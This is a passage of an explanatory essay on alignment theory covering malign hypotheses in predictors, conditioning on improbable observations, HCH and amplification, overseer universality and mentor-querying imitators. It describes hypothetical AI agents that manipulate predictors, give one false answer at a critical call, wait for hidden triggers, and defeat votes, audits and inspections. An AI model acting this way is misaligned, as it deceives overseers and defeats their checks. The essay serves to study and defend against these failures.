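The stipulation is also hard to state precisely. A rule against miracles would fail because the simulators in Matolcsi's story only have to show an approving President, which is an ordinary observation. Hypotheses are programs that aren't labeled as simulations, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever run a given computation. Excluding every universe that contains simulators might exclude the true one, since people on Earth may one day simulate the predictor. The rule would have to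 specify that the predictor is the original machine and not one of the copies. That requires a way to locate the predictor in the world, which physicalism is an attempt to supply.

The predictor also cannot simply resolve to resist manipulation. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could remove simulators' reason to simulate it by refusing to do what they want. Another replies that the agent would not recognize malign hypotheses as malign. Its world model would just start to predict that most actions end badly, and it would have no other beliefs to act on.

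Matolcsi's weighting avoids deciding which hypotheses count as simulations, but it requires knowing how much a decision matters in each possible world, which depends on what people value. Kosoy accepts that this would work for an AI that already knew the right values. An AI that has to learn them by observing people is again vulnerable to capture, because simulators can show it beings who look human but have different values.

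## Why conditioning on improbable observations favours malign hypotheses

Users can add to a predictor's evidence by conditioning, which means asking for predictions given that some statement is true or that some text has appeared, whether or not this is so. Someone who wants better safety research than people produce today might condition on seeing a paper dated thirty years in the future and have the predictor write out the contents. The more the user demands of the paper, the less likely ordinary events are to produce it, and malign hypotheses can gain weight as a result.

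### How far the odds can move

Let M stand for the malign hypotheses taken together, H for the ordinary ones and E for the observation the user supplies. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

P(M | E) / P(H | E) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator cannot exceed 1, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most 1/P(E | H). *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post about using predictors to do alignment research, assumes that manipulative agents always satisfy the user's condition. The numerator is then 1, and a condition with natural probability x multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/x.

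Suppose the odds of the malign hypotheses against the ordinary ones start at 1 to 1 million. The observation has a probability of one in a billion under the ordinary hypotheses and one in a hundred under the malign ones. The likelihood ratio is 10 million, so the odds become 10 to 1 and the malign hypotheses hold about 91 percent of the weight. If the ordinary probability is 0.1 instead, the odds can't rise above 1 to 100,000, even if the malign hypotheses predict the observation with certainty. If they still give it a probability of one in a hundred, their odds fall to 1 to 10 million.

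At prior odds of one in a million, the malign hypotheses start about 20 bits behind. A likelihood ratio of 10 million in their favour adds about 23 bits, so one sentence from the user can take them from negligible to dominant.

Real data almost never raise the odds of malign hypotheses by a large factor. If the ordinary hypotheses describe the world correctly, the likelihood ratio of malign to ordinary hypotheses has an expected value of at most 1. The chance that an observation multiplies the malign odds by k or more is therefore at most 1/k, or 1 in 10 million for a factor of 10 million. But this bound applies only to observations that nobody selected, and a user who conditions on a remarkable paper has picked it partly because it is rare.

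### When malign agents would produce the observation

The numerator is an average over all the malign hypotheses, and it is large only if the agents in them expect the query and gain something by producing the observation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a misaligned AI in our own future need only publish alignment research that would manipulate people if a predictor showed it to them earlier. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, simulators have a similar reason to recreate the moments when people ask an oracle something important. Agents seem to have little reason to fake ordinary observations, such as a day's weather in a small town.

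An improbable observation favours malign hypotheses only if they give it a higher probability than ordinary hypotheses do. If a user conditions on a particular record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, both kinds of hypothesis give it a probability of 2^(−1,000), so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record favours neither. The exception is a malign hypothesis whose agents know which sequence the user will pick. Suppose instead that the user announces in advance that a certain 30-bit number will have a special meaning, then conditions on a random number generator producing it. Ordinary hypotheses give that result a probability of about one in a billion, but simulators who know about the announcement can supply the number. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that lucky random numbers may raise the probability a predictor assigns to being in a simulation, which matters for schemes that condition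 on a random event erasing the predictor's answer.

A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argued that if the agents have to guess the condition and succeed with probability p, the odds grow only by a factor of p/x. As a possible defence, users could therefore prepare ten equally good conditions and pick one at random, so that p is at most 0.1.

The reply in the same thread considers four mutually exclusive helpful events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the agents match it with probability 1/4, so the odds double. But the user could instead have conditioned on "one of these four events happens", which has a natural probability of 1/2 and also at most doubles the odds. Picking at random is therefore no safer here than using a vaguer condition. The replier wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

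### Seeing a paper, assuming a fact and setting a fact

Suppose the user wants a paper from 2056 that describes a working method for making powerful AI safe. The user can put this request to a predictor in three ways, which lead to different inferences.

The user can condition on seeing the text. Genuine research would explain it, but so would a forger who put a false date on it, a novelist, an AI that wrote it to manipulate readers, or a simulator. Forgery and fiction limit the danger because they are ordinary explanations, so they raise the denominator of the malign odds. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they produce such a text, the malign odds in the example rise only from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The predictor will probably continue the paper as fiction, which is useless but mostly harmless.

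A user who wants real research will try to exclude the fiction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests conditioning on further observations, such as detailed reviews from other sources and cryptographically signed endorsements by researchers. These rule out most forgers and novelists, but not an AI or a simulator that can fake any observation. The extra conditioning therefore makes the answer more dangerous as well as more useful. If the ordinary probability falls back to one in a billion while the malign one stays at one in a hundred, the odds return to 10 to 1 in favour of the malign hypothesis.

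This problem gets worse as AI improves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Impressive research may likewise become more likely to come from an AI than from humans.

The user might instead condition on someone having found a working method by 2056. This excludes forgery and fiction, since a false paper doesn't make the method real. It probably lowers the numerator too, because malign agents now need a working method and not just a convincing text. But an AI that has a working method can still write something else in the paper. A later fact is also still evidence about earlier events. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, news that someone finds treasure tomorrow implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly,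 an unlikely success by 2056 can imply that a powerful AI is already active.

Many predictors cannot be conditioned on a claim being true. A model of text, for example, can be conditioned on a paper appearing, but not on the paper being right. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a design that is meant to allow both kinds of condition by recording "this source claimed x" separately from "x is true". This helps only if the predictor interprets "x is true" as intended.

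The last option is to intervene, which means setting the fact from outside and leaving beliefs about its causes as they were. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on this choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, because in the records box 1 was open only when the prize was there. If it treats the choice as an intervention, written do(box 1), the probability stays at one half:

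P(prize in 1 | box 1) = 1, but P(prize in 1 | do(box 1)) = 1/2

A user who asks for a successful paper is in much the same position, since wanting the paper is no evidence that the research succeeded. Ortega and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that condition on reaching a goal and then take whatever actions they predict. Choosing a goal is no evidence about the hidden state of the world, but conditioning treats it as evidence. Under an intervention, the odds that a hidden AI already exists, or that the predictor is in a simulation, stay at one in a million, though a misaligned AI could still arise between the intervention and 2056.

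Intervening requires a causal model, and the predictor may not have one. Suppose someone places the prize only after seeing which box the model has chosen, and always puts it in that box. The records could look the same as before, but do(box 1) would now guarantee that the prize is in box 1. As Ortega and colleagues stress, probabilities alone do not determine what an intervention would do. The programs in a universal mixture only assign probabilities to observations, and nothing in them marks which part one would change to set a fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore builds its hypotheses from explicit causal models. It concedes that its formalism cannot tell some of them apart, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse holds.

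The user also has to decide where to intervene. If the user set the paper's existence directly, the paper would no longer depend on the researchers who would have written it, and nothing would determine what it says. The user would do better to set an earlier cause, such as thirty years of generous funding, and read whatever the researchers then find, which may be nothing.

### Remedies and their costs

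The simplest remedy is to condition on something less improbable. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the broadest condition that would still produce the desired result, because every unnecessary detail makes the condition less probable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests ordering conditions from most to least likely, measuring how much the answers improve, and stopping when they no longer do. Past that point the predictor can't do better, so a less likely condition only adds risk. The drawback of more probable conditions is that the answers may be little better than what people would have written anyway.

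Splitting a task into small steps can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose malign agents always satisfy the condition and their odds start at one in a million. A single condition with a probability of one in a billion raises these odds to 1,000 to 1. Three separate queries, each with a condition of one in a thousand, raise the odds to only 1 in 1,000 per query, for a total risk of about 0.3 percent.

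This works only if the queries are separate. If the user feeds one answer into the next query, the predictor has to account for all the research at once. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that a year's research is even less likely to appear overnight than over a year. So the user needs a problem that splits into parts that people can solve independently, and many important problems may not split this way.

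Each extra query also runs the initial risk again. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* puts the chance of an honest answer at

nx / (nx + 1 − n)

where n is the prior probability that no manipulator is present and x is the natural probability of the condition. Take n = 0.9 and a plan with two independent parts. If each part has a natural probability of 10 percent, one query for the whole plan gives an honest answer about 8 percent of the time, while two separate queries both do so about 22 percent of the time. If the parts have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the single query is slightly better, at 45 percent against 42. These figures treat the risks as independent. If the predictor already knows whether a manipulator exists and only the user is unsure, further queries add much less risk.

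Users can also look for conditions that are fairly likely in honest worlds and unlikely in the others. For example, a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories makes it less likely that anyone builds a misaligned AI in the following decades. But if a misaligned AI that already exists can fake news reports of the disaster, conditioning on those reports makes its existence more probable. If the disaster has a natural probability of 1 in 100, the odds that such an AI exists could rise by a factor of 100. This remedy therefore works against future manipulators but can raise the probability of existing ones, including simulators.

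The remaining remedy is to refuse any query whose condition is less probable than some floor. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* sets the floor at the prior odds of a manipulative AI times the odds that some other plan would succeed. If the prior odds are one in a million and the other plan's odds are even, the floor is one in a million. The answer to a query at the floor has a 50 percent chance of coming from a manipulator, so the rule excludes queries that are never worth making but doesn't guarantee that the rest are safe.

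A stricter floor on the probability of conditions limits the posterior weight of the malign hypotheses. That weight is P(M) P(E | M) / P(E), which is at most P(M)/P(E). If their prior weight is one in a million and the system refuses every condition with a probability below 1 in 10,000, their posterior weight cannot exceed 1 percent. Nobody has to decide which hypotheses are malign to apply the floor, because P(E) is the predictor's own probability for the condition. The floor can be lower if agents are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

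The guarantee still depends on an upper limit on the prior weight of malign hypotheses, and people disagree about that limit. If the weight is already 1 percent, no improbable condition passes the test. The floor also cannot apply to exact wording, because a page of ordinary prose, like the coin tosses, has a tiny probability under every hypothesis. The user would have to condition instead on a broad event, such as the appearance of some paper that fits a description, and let the predictor generate the wording. Even then, most of the queries that would make a powerful predictor worth building may fall below the floor.

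*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that when a condition contradicts the data, the conditional probability is undefined, so any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, it proposes using a second copy of the predictor to estimate whether showing people the answer would cause harm. That copy should not assume the user's condition is true, because the same malign hypotheses could then determine its estimate too.

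## Predicting humans for amplification and HCH

Amplification combines many modest forecasts, each about how a particular person would answer a question, into an answer that the person could not have reached alone, whereas conditioning on a remarkable paper relies on one ambitious forecast.

### HCH and the training loop

Christiano defined HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in 2016. A human, whom he calls Hugh, receives a question and may ask a machine other questions. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies, so a hard question can be divided among a tree of copies. For example, Hugh might see that three lemmas would be enough to prove a conjecture. He would then pass each lemma to a copy, who would either prove it or split it again.

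This definition doesn't always pick out a single set of answers. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, no copy ever works on it. If questions can go round in circles, several sets of answers may satisfy the definition, and one commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. One way to make the tree end is to require each copy to ask only smaller questions than the one it received. Christiano guessed that a finite tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each to think might get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic.

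Nobody can employ a billion copies of Hugh, so a predictor has to stand in for them. It could predict what the whole tree of copies would say. In Christiano's more practical version, the predictor forecasts only what one human would say after consulting its own answers. He expects this version to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. Amplification makes a stronger question-answerer from many calls to a weaker model, and distillation trains a new model to give the stronger system's answers directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers a question with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

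1. A human H takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the model X, and writes an answer. The system records each step.

2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and answer.

3. H′ takes H's place. It receives new questions, consults X and writes the answers.

4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the human has to work without its help. X then learns to answer the easiest questions, which helps the human answer slightly harder ones, and so on. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this with AlphaGoZero, a Go program whose network learned to imitate the results of a search that used the network itself. The post expresses the hope that the whole system stays aligned because each copy of the model acts only as a human assistant would. According to the post, this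 requires that both distillation and amplification preserve alignment, and that at least some people can keep improving their abilities by delegating.

H′ predicts a human's decisions, and X predicts what the human and the model would say together. If an idealized predictor fills both roles, malign hypotheses can influence either one.

### How one false answer spreads

Many of the questions in this loop are unusual. H′ has to predict how H would respond to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing, so Christiano and his co-authors retrain H′ throughout. Late in training, the subanswers may contain ideas that no person has seen. Two hypotheses can both fit everything H has said so far and still predict different responses to these ideas.

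The method also saves labour because it doesn't ask the human for most answers. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and was called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. H′ supplied the other answers. If no human ever answers the same call, a false answer from H′ goes undetected, and the hypothesis that produced it is not penalized.

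A false answer also affects later reasoning, because someone higher in the tree treats it as a finding and builds on it. It then enters the training data, X learns to reproduce it as the correct answer, and H′ consults that version of X in the next round. The 2018 experiments showed a mild, non-malicious form of this, in which accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty because a harder answer depends on several easier ones being right.

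Suppose each copy asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below the root. The number of calls is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

If each call fails independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,111,111 ≈ 0.67

Reducing this to 1 percent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 110 million per call. Christiano's ten-level tree is larger, with about 1.1 billion calls, so a failure rate of one in a million would give about 1,100 failures.

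Most independent failures would do little damage, though. Ninety percent of the calls are at the bottom of the tree, where somebody compares each answer with nine others. The chance of a failure at the root or in one of the ten calls just below it is only about 11 in a million.

Malign failures can be much worse than this. The same predictor answers every call, so agents inside a dominant hypothesis can supply a false lemma in one call and falsely confirm it in another. They can also answer 1,111,110 calls correctly and give a false answer only at the root, which makes the final answer false even though the error rate is below one per million calls.

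The agents would have to recognize the root. Singling out one call by its number takes about 20 bits, which would make their hypothesis a million times less probable. But they may be able to recognize the root by its wording, since a request to design a successor AI looks nothing like a request to check a sum.

### Goals that locate a human with the universal prior

In amplification, the universal prior stands in for whatever the learning system actually does. Two other proposals define an AI's goal using the universal prior or something close to it.

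The first is Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal through what people would conclude after ideal reflection, without listing their values. Christiano starts with recorded data about a particular person and uses a prior over programs to find a model that reproduces the data. The AI's goal is whatever the modelled person would write down after a very long deliberation with vast computing resources. The AI reasons about how the deliberation would end, so nobody has to run it.

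A program that simulates a distant civilization might also fit the data, if its inhabitants reproduce the recordings and then write down a goal of their own. Capture would then corrupt more than one answer, because the AI would pursue the inhabitants' goal from then on. Christiano considered capping the fitted program's computing power at a level that allows a model of a brain but not a simulation of a universe. That excludes full simulations, but Kosoy's objection to priors that favour fast programs still applies, since a program can reason about simulators without simulating their universe. Christiano has since said that he does not consider the formalization an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

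Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", dates from a decade later. A researcher receives a file with a question, works on it for a while and saves an answer in a second file. The formal goal locates both files within hypotheses about the world, replaces the question with a different one, and finds what the answer would have been. The researcher in the altered history can request further intervals, which makes the scheme resemble HCH. The final answer determines what the AI should maximize.

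Leake relies on a question file large and distinctive enough that nothing else in the world matches it by accident. But simulators would match it deliberately, since simulating the researcher's office reproduces the file however long it is. QACI therefore still needs a prior that favours the original office over the simulated one.

### Votes, tests and ordinary questions

The obvious remedy for independent failures is to run each call three times and take a majority vote. If each call has a one in a million chance of failing, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion, and the chance of an error anywhere in the tree falls from 67 percent to about 3 in a million.

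However, three runs of one predictor share its hypotheses. If malign hypotheses hold 97 percent of the weight and each run draws its answer at random according to the weights, the false answer wins the vote 99.7 percent of the time. If they hold 1 percent, it wins about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps only if malign hypotheses hold less than half the weight, and it makes the false answer more likely if they hold most of it. Predictors built on different priors would be a better check, unless the same agents do well under all of them.

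Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly and trains the model to behave well on them, but testers can't produce some of the inputs that trigger bad behavior. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes, and testers can't show it those factors without first finding them. Christiano suggests letting the tester describe the situation ("the model sees that someone has factored RSA-2048") and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to estimate what the model would do. But agents in a malign hypothesis may be waiting for a trigger that nobody thinks to describe.

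Christiano would also restrict the human's questions to a small, ordinary set on which the person behaves sensibly, so each call would see only a fragment of the problem. This could remove the wording that lets malign agents recognize the important call, which would restore the 20-bit penalty for finding it. People could also check a sample of the answers. But small questions make a larger tree, the root question is hard to disguise, and nobody knows whether people can break every important problem into ordinary pieces. Christiano also notes that a person who sees only small inputs can't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. In a different approach, the imitator calls in the real human whenever its hypotheses disagree.

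### An overseer who knows what the model knows

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes why an agent can be hard to supervise even when the supervisor is smarter. Suppose an overseer B rewards an agent A for an output y, whose real value to B is U(y). If A cannot improve on B's estimate of U(y), then A gets the most reward by producing what B really wants. But A may know something about y that B doesn't. An AI asked for an original story might copy one from an obscure book, and a smarter overseer who hasn't read the book would still reward it.

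Christiano's notion of universality is meant to say what such an overseer would need. Roughly, an overseer is universal if we would trust its beliefs over those of any program in a given class, whatever we learned about either. Let E stand for our own expectations, E¹ for the overseer's and E² for those of the program under oversight. The overseer's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

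E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

Our best guess at X is always what we expect the overseer to believe about X. If the program has a plan to trick the overseer, the program knows that plan, so a universal overseer should know it too.

Christiano proposes two ways to use HCH against malign hypotheses. HCH could inspect the hypotheses and discard the malign ones, since a hypothesis that pursues a goal presumably represents that goal somewhere. Or HCH could supply a better prior, an idea he develops further in his work on learning the prior. If that prior is better than the one used by the agents in the malign hypotheses, those hypotheses should predict less well than HCH and lose influence.

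Even HCH with real humans might go wrong, because ideas that spread through an enormous tree compete, and the ones that win may be harmful. Christiano therefore proposes having HCH check its own transcripts three times and take a majority vote. If a computation goes bad with probability ε and a check takes k times as much work, the chance that a bad one gets through is on the order of k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, that is about 1 in 100 million. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate, harder case.

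No one knows whether HCH is universal. The definition of universality also depends on whose expectations E describes and on what counts as a reasonable way to ascribe beliefs to a program. A training process could compute a deceptive plan and leave only the resulting responses in the network, like entries in a table. The network might then not represent the plan, so the overseer would have to understand the whole training process. With a malign hypothesis, the overseer might have to follow the reasoning of an entire simulated civilization.

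The oversight is also circular, because in practice the overseer consists largely of the predictor's own forecasts of humans. Malign hypotheses that control those forecasts can make the inspection report no problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which Amp(M) inspects M each time M changes. Starting with real people and inspecting every new model helps catch faults that are visible early, but a hypothesis that deviates only once can pass all the early inspections.

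### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation, easy to tell from any real person. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so anyone who claims otherwise needs an unusually careful argument.

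They then go through six such arguments. In several, a subroutine of the imitator pursues a goal and takes over the whole imitator. For example, good prediction may require deciding what to think about next, and the subroutine that decides this might seize the world's resources to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this subroutine would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world, though it has never seen them do so. Until the computation finishes, its choices change only the computation, and after that its job is over. A model that covers only the computation therefore explains everything it has observed. A model that also includes Earth needs extra rules for how each possible choice would change things there, including choices never made. Knowing all about the planet doesn't supply those rules, so the subroutine should prefer the simpler model and has no reason to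 attempt a takeover.

A second version is that anything able to imitate human planning contains a planner, and that a planner will find it useful to control people. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A planner inside the imitator might work out which emails would get a factory to make computers, but the factory won't make them unless something sends the emails.

They also consider a subroutine that imitates well during training so that it can act on its own goals later. During training, it only approves the output of another part that does the imitating, and they write that "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

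These replies don't settle the malign case, because the agents in a malign hypothesis are not subroutines aimed at accurate prediction. They learn about the user through their own research, without needing to see their output change anything on Earth. An ideal Bayesian mixture also has no parameters that training could erode, and a malign hypothesis loses no weight while its agents wait to act.

The opening argument has a similar gap. No human has ever taken over the world, which is strong evidence against hypotheses that predict people often do. But it is no evidence against a hypothesis that matches humans perfectly until one important question. Even a very good imitator is only good on average, and the error bounds allow it a few confident mistakes. Those mistakes may also look human. In amplification, the imitator might falsely state that a proposed design is safe, and humans often make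 false statements.

So the argument needs Cohen and Hutter's separate reply to Christiano, which is about complexity. They compare his hypothesis, in which intelligent beings broadcast data from some world where a user is making an important and exploitable decision, with one that draws the data from the same range of worlds without any such beings. Both hypotheses have to specify our world and where in it the data come from, so including the beings saves no bits there. Cohen and Hutter think it takes more bits to describe beings who would go to this trouble for a remote and uncertain benefit than to define an important and exploitable world, which is all the second hypothesis has to add.

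Christiano estimates the opposite for this last comparison, and nobody has good figures for either length. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. Matolcsi's farmer could answer that simulators have more reason to deceive an important oracle than to deceive him.

A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* extends the safety argument to amplification. If each round adds one human and two copies of the previous model, and the first model is useless, then after n rounds the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. The commenter considers this safe because imitation is safe, but does not consider it safe to have the model try to earn reward from the group. After 20 rounds the group has about a million members. The fact that no single human has taken over the world is weaker evidence that a group of that size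 is safe, especially if it can think very fast and shares a single predictor.

Critics also object that history doesn't show what a person would do with sudden, overwhelming power, because nobody has had it. One reply is that there would be many imitators, none of which would gain such power overnight. This reply is weaker if they all run the same captured predictor.

### What became of amplification

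The 2018 experiments involved no real humans, though OpenAI said at the time that it planned to use them later. The experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. Christiano and colleagues found that X learned these tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but with about twice as much computation per question. They note that the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real problems. In 2021 OpenAI applied a related idea with human feedback, training a model to summarize whole books by summarizing passages and then summarizing the summaries.

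Christiano had doubts about the feasibility of amplification from early on. In *Capability amplification* (2019) he called the problem "less tractable than the other research problems" he had outlined. Amplification survives mainly as one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude instead trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. A system trained this way is no longer a pure imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models are trained to seek reward, with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive model. They show that this penalty does not reliably restrain the system when the predictive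 model is Bayesian, so a reward-seeking system tied to an imitator may be unsafe even if imitation is safe.

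## Imitators that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses by weight, so a hypothesis with 97 percent of the weight largely decides what the imitator does. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that acts alone only to the extent that its plausible hypotheses agree. Where they disagree, it asks the trusted human it is imitating, called the mentor, to choose the action.

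### How the imitator decides

Each hypothesis is a model of the mentor that assigns a probability to every possible next action. At each step, the imitator performs four operations.

1. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the mentor chose. Its own actions are no evidence about the mentor.

2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. A model gets in if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

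3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.

4. It picks an action with these probabilities. They usually sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability it hands the choice to the mentor.

Suppose four models hold 70, 20, 6 and 4 percent of the weight, and α is 0.05. The third model is included because its 6 percent is above its threshold of 4.8 percent, while the fourth is excluded because its threshold is 5 percent. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

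Suppose the top set contains two models, the intended one and a malign one favoured over it by 32 to 1. The mentor reviews engineering designs and either approves or rejects them. On ordinary designs, both models give approval a probability of 90 percent and rejection 10 percent. The lowest probabilities for the two actions sum to one, so the imitator never asks for help on these designs and behaves just as the mentor would.

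Then a dangerous design arrives. The intended model gives approval a probability of 1 percent, and the malign model gives it 99 percent. An ordinary mixture would approve the design with a probability of about 96 percent. The lowest probability that either model gives is 1 percent for both approval and rejection, so the cautious imitator has a 98 percent chance of asking the mentor. The mentor almost certainly rejects the design, and the malign model's odds fall to about 1 to 3, as they would after a successful audit. If the malign model had been certain of approval, the rejection would have reduced its weight to zero.

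The design's total chance of approval is just under 2 percent, compared with 1 percent if the mentor decided alone. While the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the mentor's own, and a query only lets the mentor choose. No action can therefore be more than twice as likely at any one step as it would be if the mentor decided alone, however much weight the malign models hold. A false answer itself triggers the check in this design, whereas a random audit catches one only if it happens to fall on the right question.

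A malign model keeps some influence if it deviates only slightly from the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses A and B equally often, and a malign model gives them 40 and 60 percent. The imitator picks A 40 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and asks the mentor the remaining 10 percent. Overall, A's share drops from 50 to 45 percent. Each query is only weak evidence against the malign model, so halving its odds takes about 34 queries, or 340 decisions.

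Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. They started the imitator with about half a million models of the agent and set α to 10^(−14). The simulation ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a restaurant in roughly 12,000 of them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit.

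### What the theorems prove

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the mentor's true policy is among the models the imitator considers, and w is that policy's prior weight. The set of models can be infinite, as long as it is countable. The environment can be almost anything, and it never has to restart. Earlier theory covered only tasks that start over, such as driving with a new car after every crash.

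The imitator only has to model the mentor, not the whole world, so it can be bigger than the thing it models. This avoids the difficulty of a predictor having to model a world that includes itself.

The first theorem concerns the top set. With the imitator in charge,

P(the true model is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w

This follows from Bayes' rule. The inverse of the true model's weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. The true model can leave the top set only if that happens. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that it ever leaves is at most 1 in 1,000.

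The next theorem limits the queries. Write θₜ for the probability of a query at step t and |A| for the number of possible actions. Then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The theorem bounds the sum of the cubes, so queries become rarer but need not stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

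The bound grows very fast as w shrinks. Since α must be below w, a smaller w can require a smaller α, and halving both multiplies the bound by about 16. For the travel agent, if all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50, although the imitator asked only 487 questions. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and say they may have missed a better proof.

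The theorem about bad events compares two histories, one in which the imitator runs and one in which the mentor makes every choice. Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps under the mentor, let s be the right-hand side of the query bound, and let r = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²s / [log r − 3 log log(1 + r^(1/3))]³

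This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 1/100 and 1,000 steps, it exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, unless p is below about 10^(−21,000). In practice, the limit is mostly useful for things the mentor would never do, for which it is zero. The only remaining risk is then that the true model leaves the top set, which has probability at most α/w.

Christiano asked whether one could instead keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the mentor's. Cohen thought the method could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the problem was his proof technique, not the algorithm.

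The result about bad events also requires that the environment and the mentor react to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Kosoy doubted that this holds exactly, because a person and an AI taking the same action are different physical events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. Another commenter noted that the theorems cover only the imitator's output, while a malign hypothesis might also do harm through the physical side effects of computing it. The commenter's best answer was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

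The mentor has to be available for as long as the imitator runs, and users have to set α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w but have no general method for estimating w. They also concede that any real person will differ from every computational model to some extent, so realizability will often fail.

### How many questions the mentor must answer

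Christiano raised the main objection in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper. His example has N equally likely models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest, which are right. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, because one model disagrees with all the others each time, so it has to ask for help on every decision.

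The number of queries therefore grows like N, which is 1/w, while the total error of an ordinary Bayesian predictor grows only like the logarithm of 1/w. If w is 2^(−1,000), the Bayesian predictor's total error is limited to about 1,000 bits, but the number of queries is on the order of 2^1,000. Christiano suspected that the real w was below 2^(−10^14).

Cohen replied that ordinary data would remove most of the wrong models quickly. He guessed that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict a given paragraph of text. As long as that holds, each answer removes about half of the remaining wrong models, so the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of those models. Eventually only competent models remain, some of them treacherous. The true model's weight then depends on how its prior weight compares with theirs.

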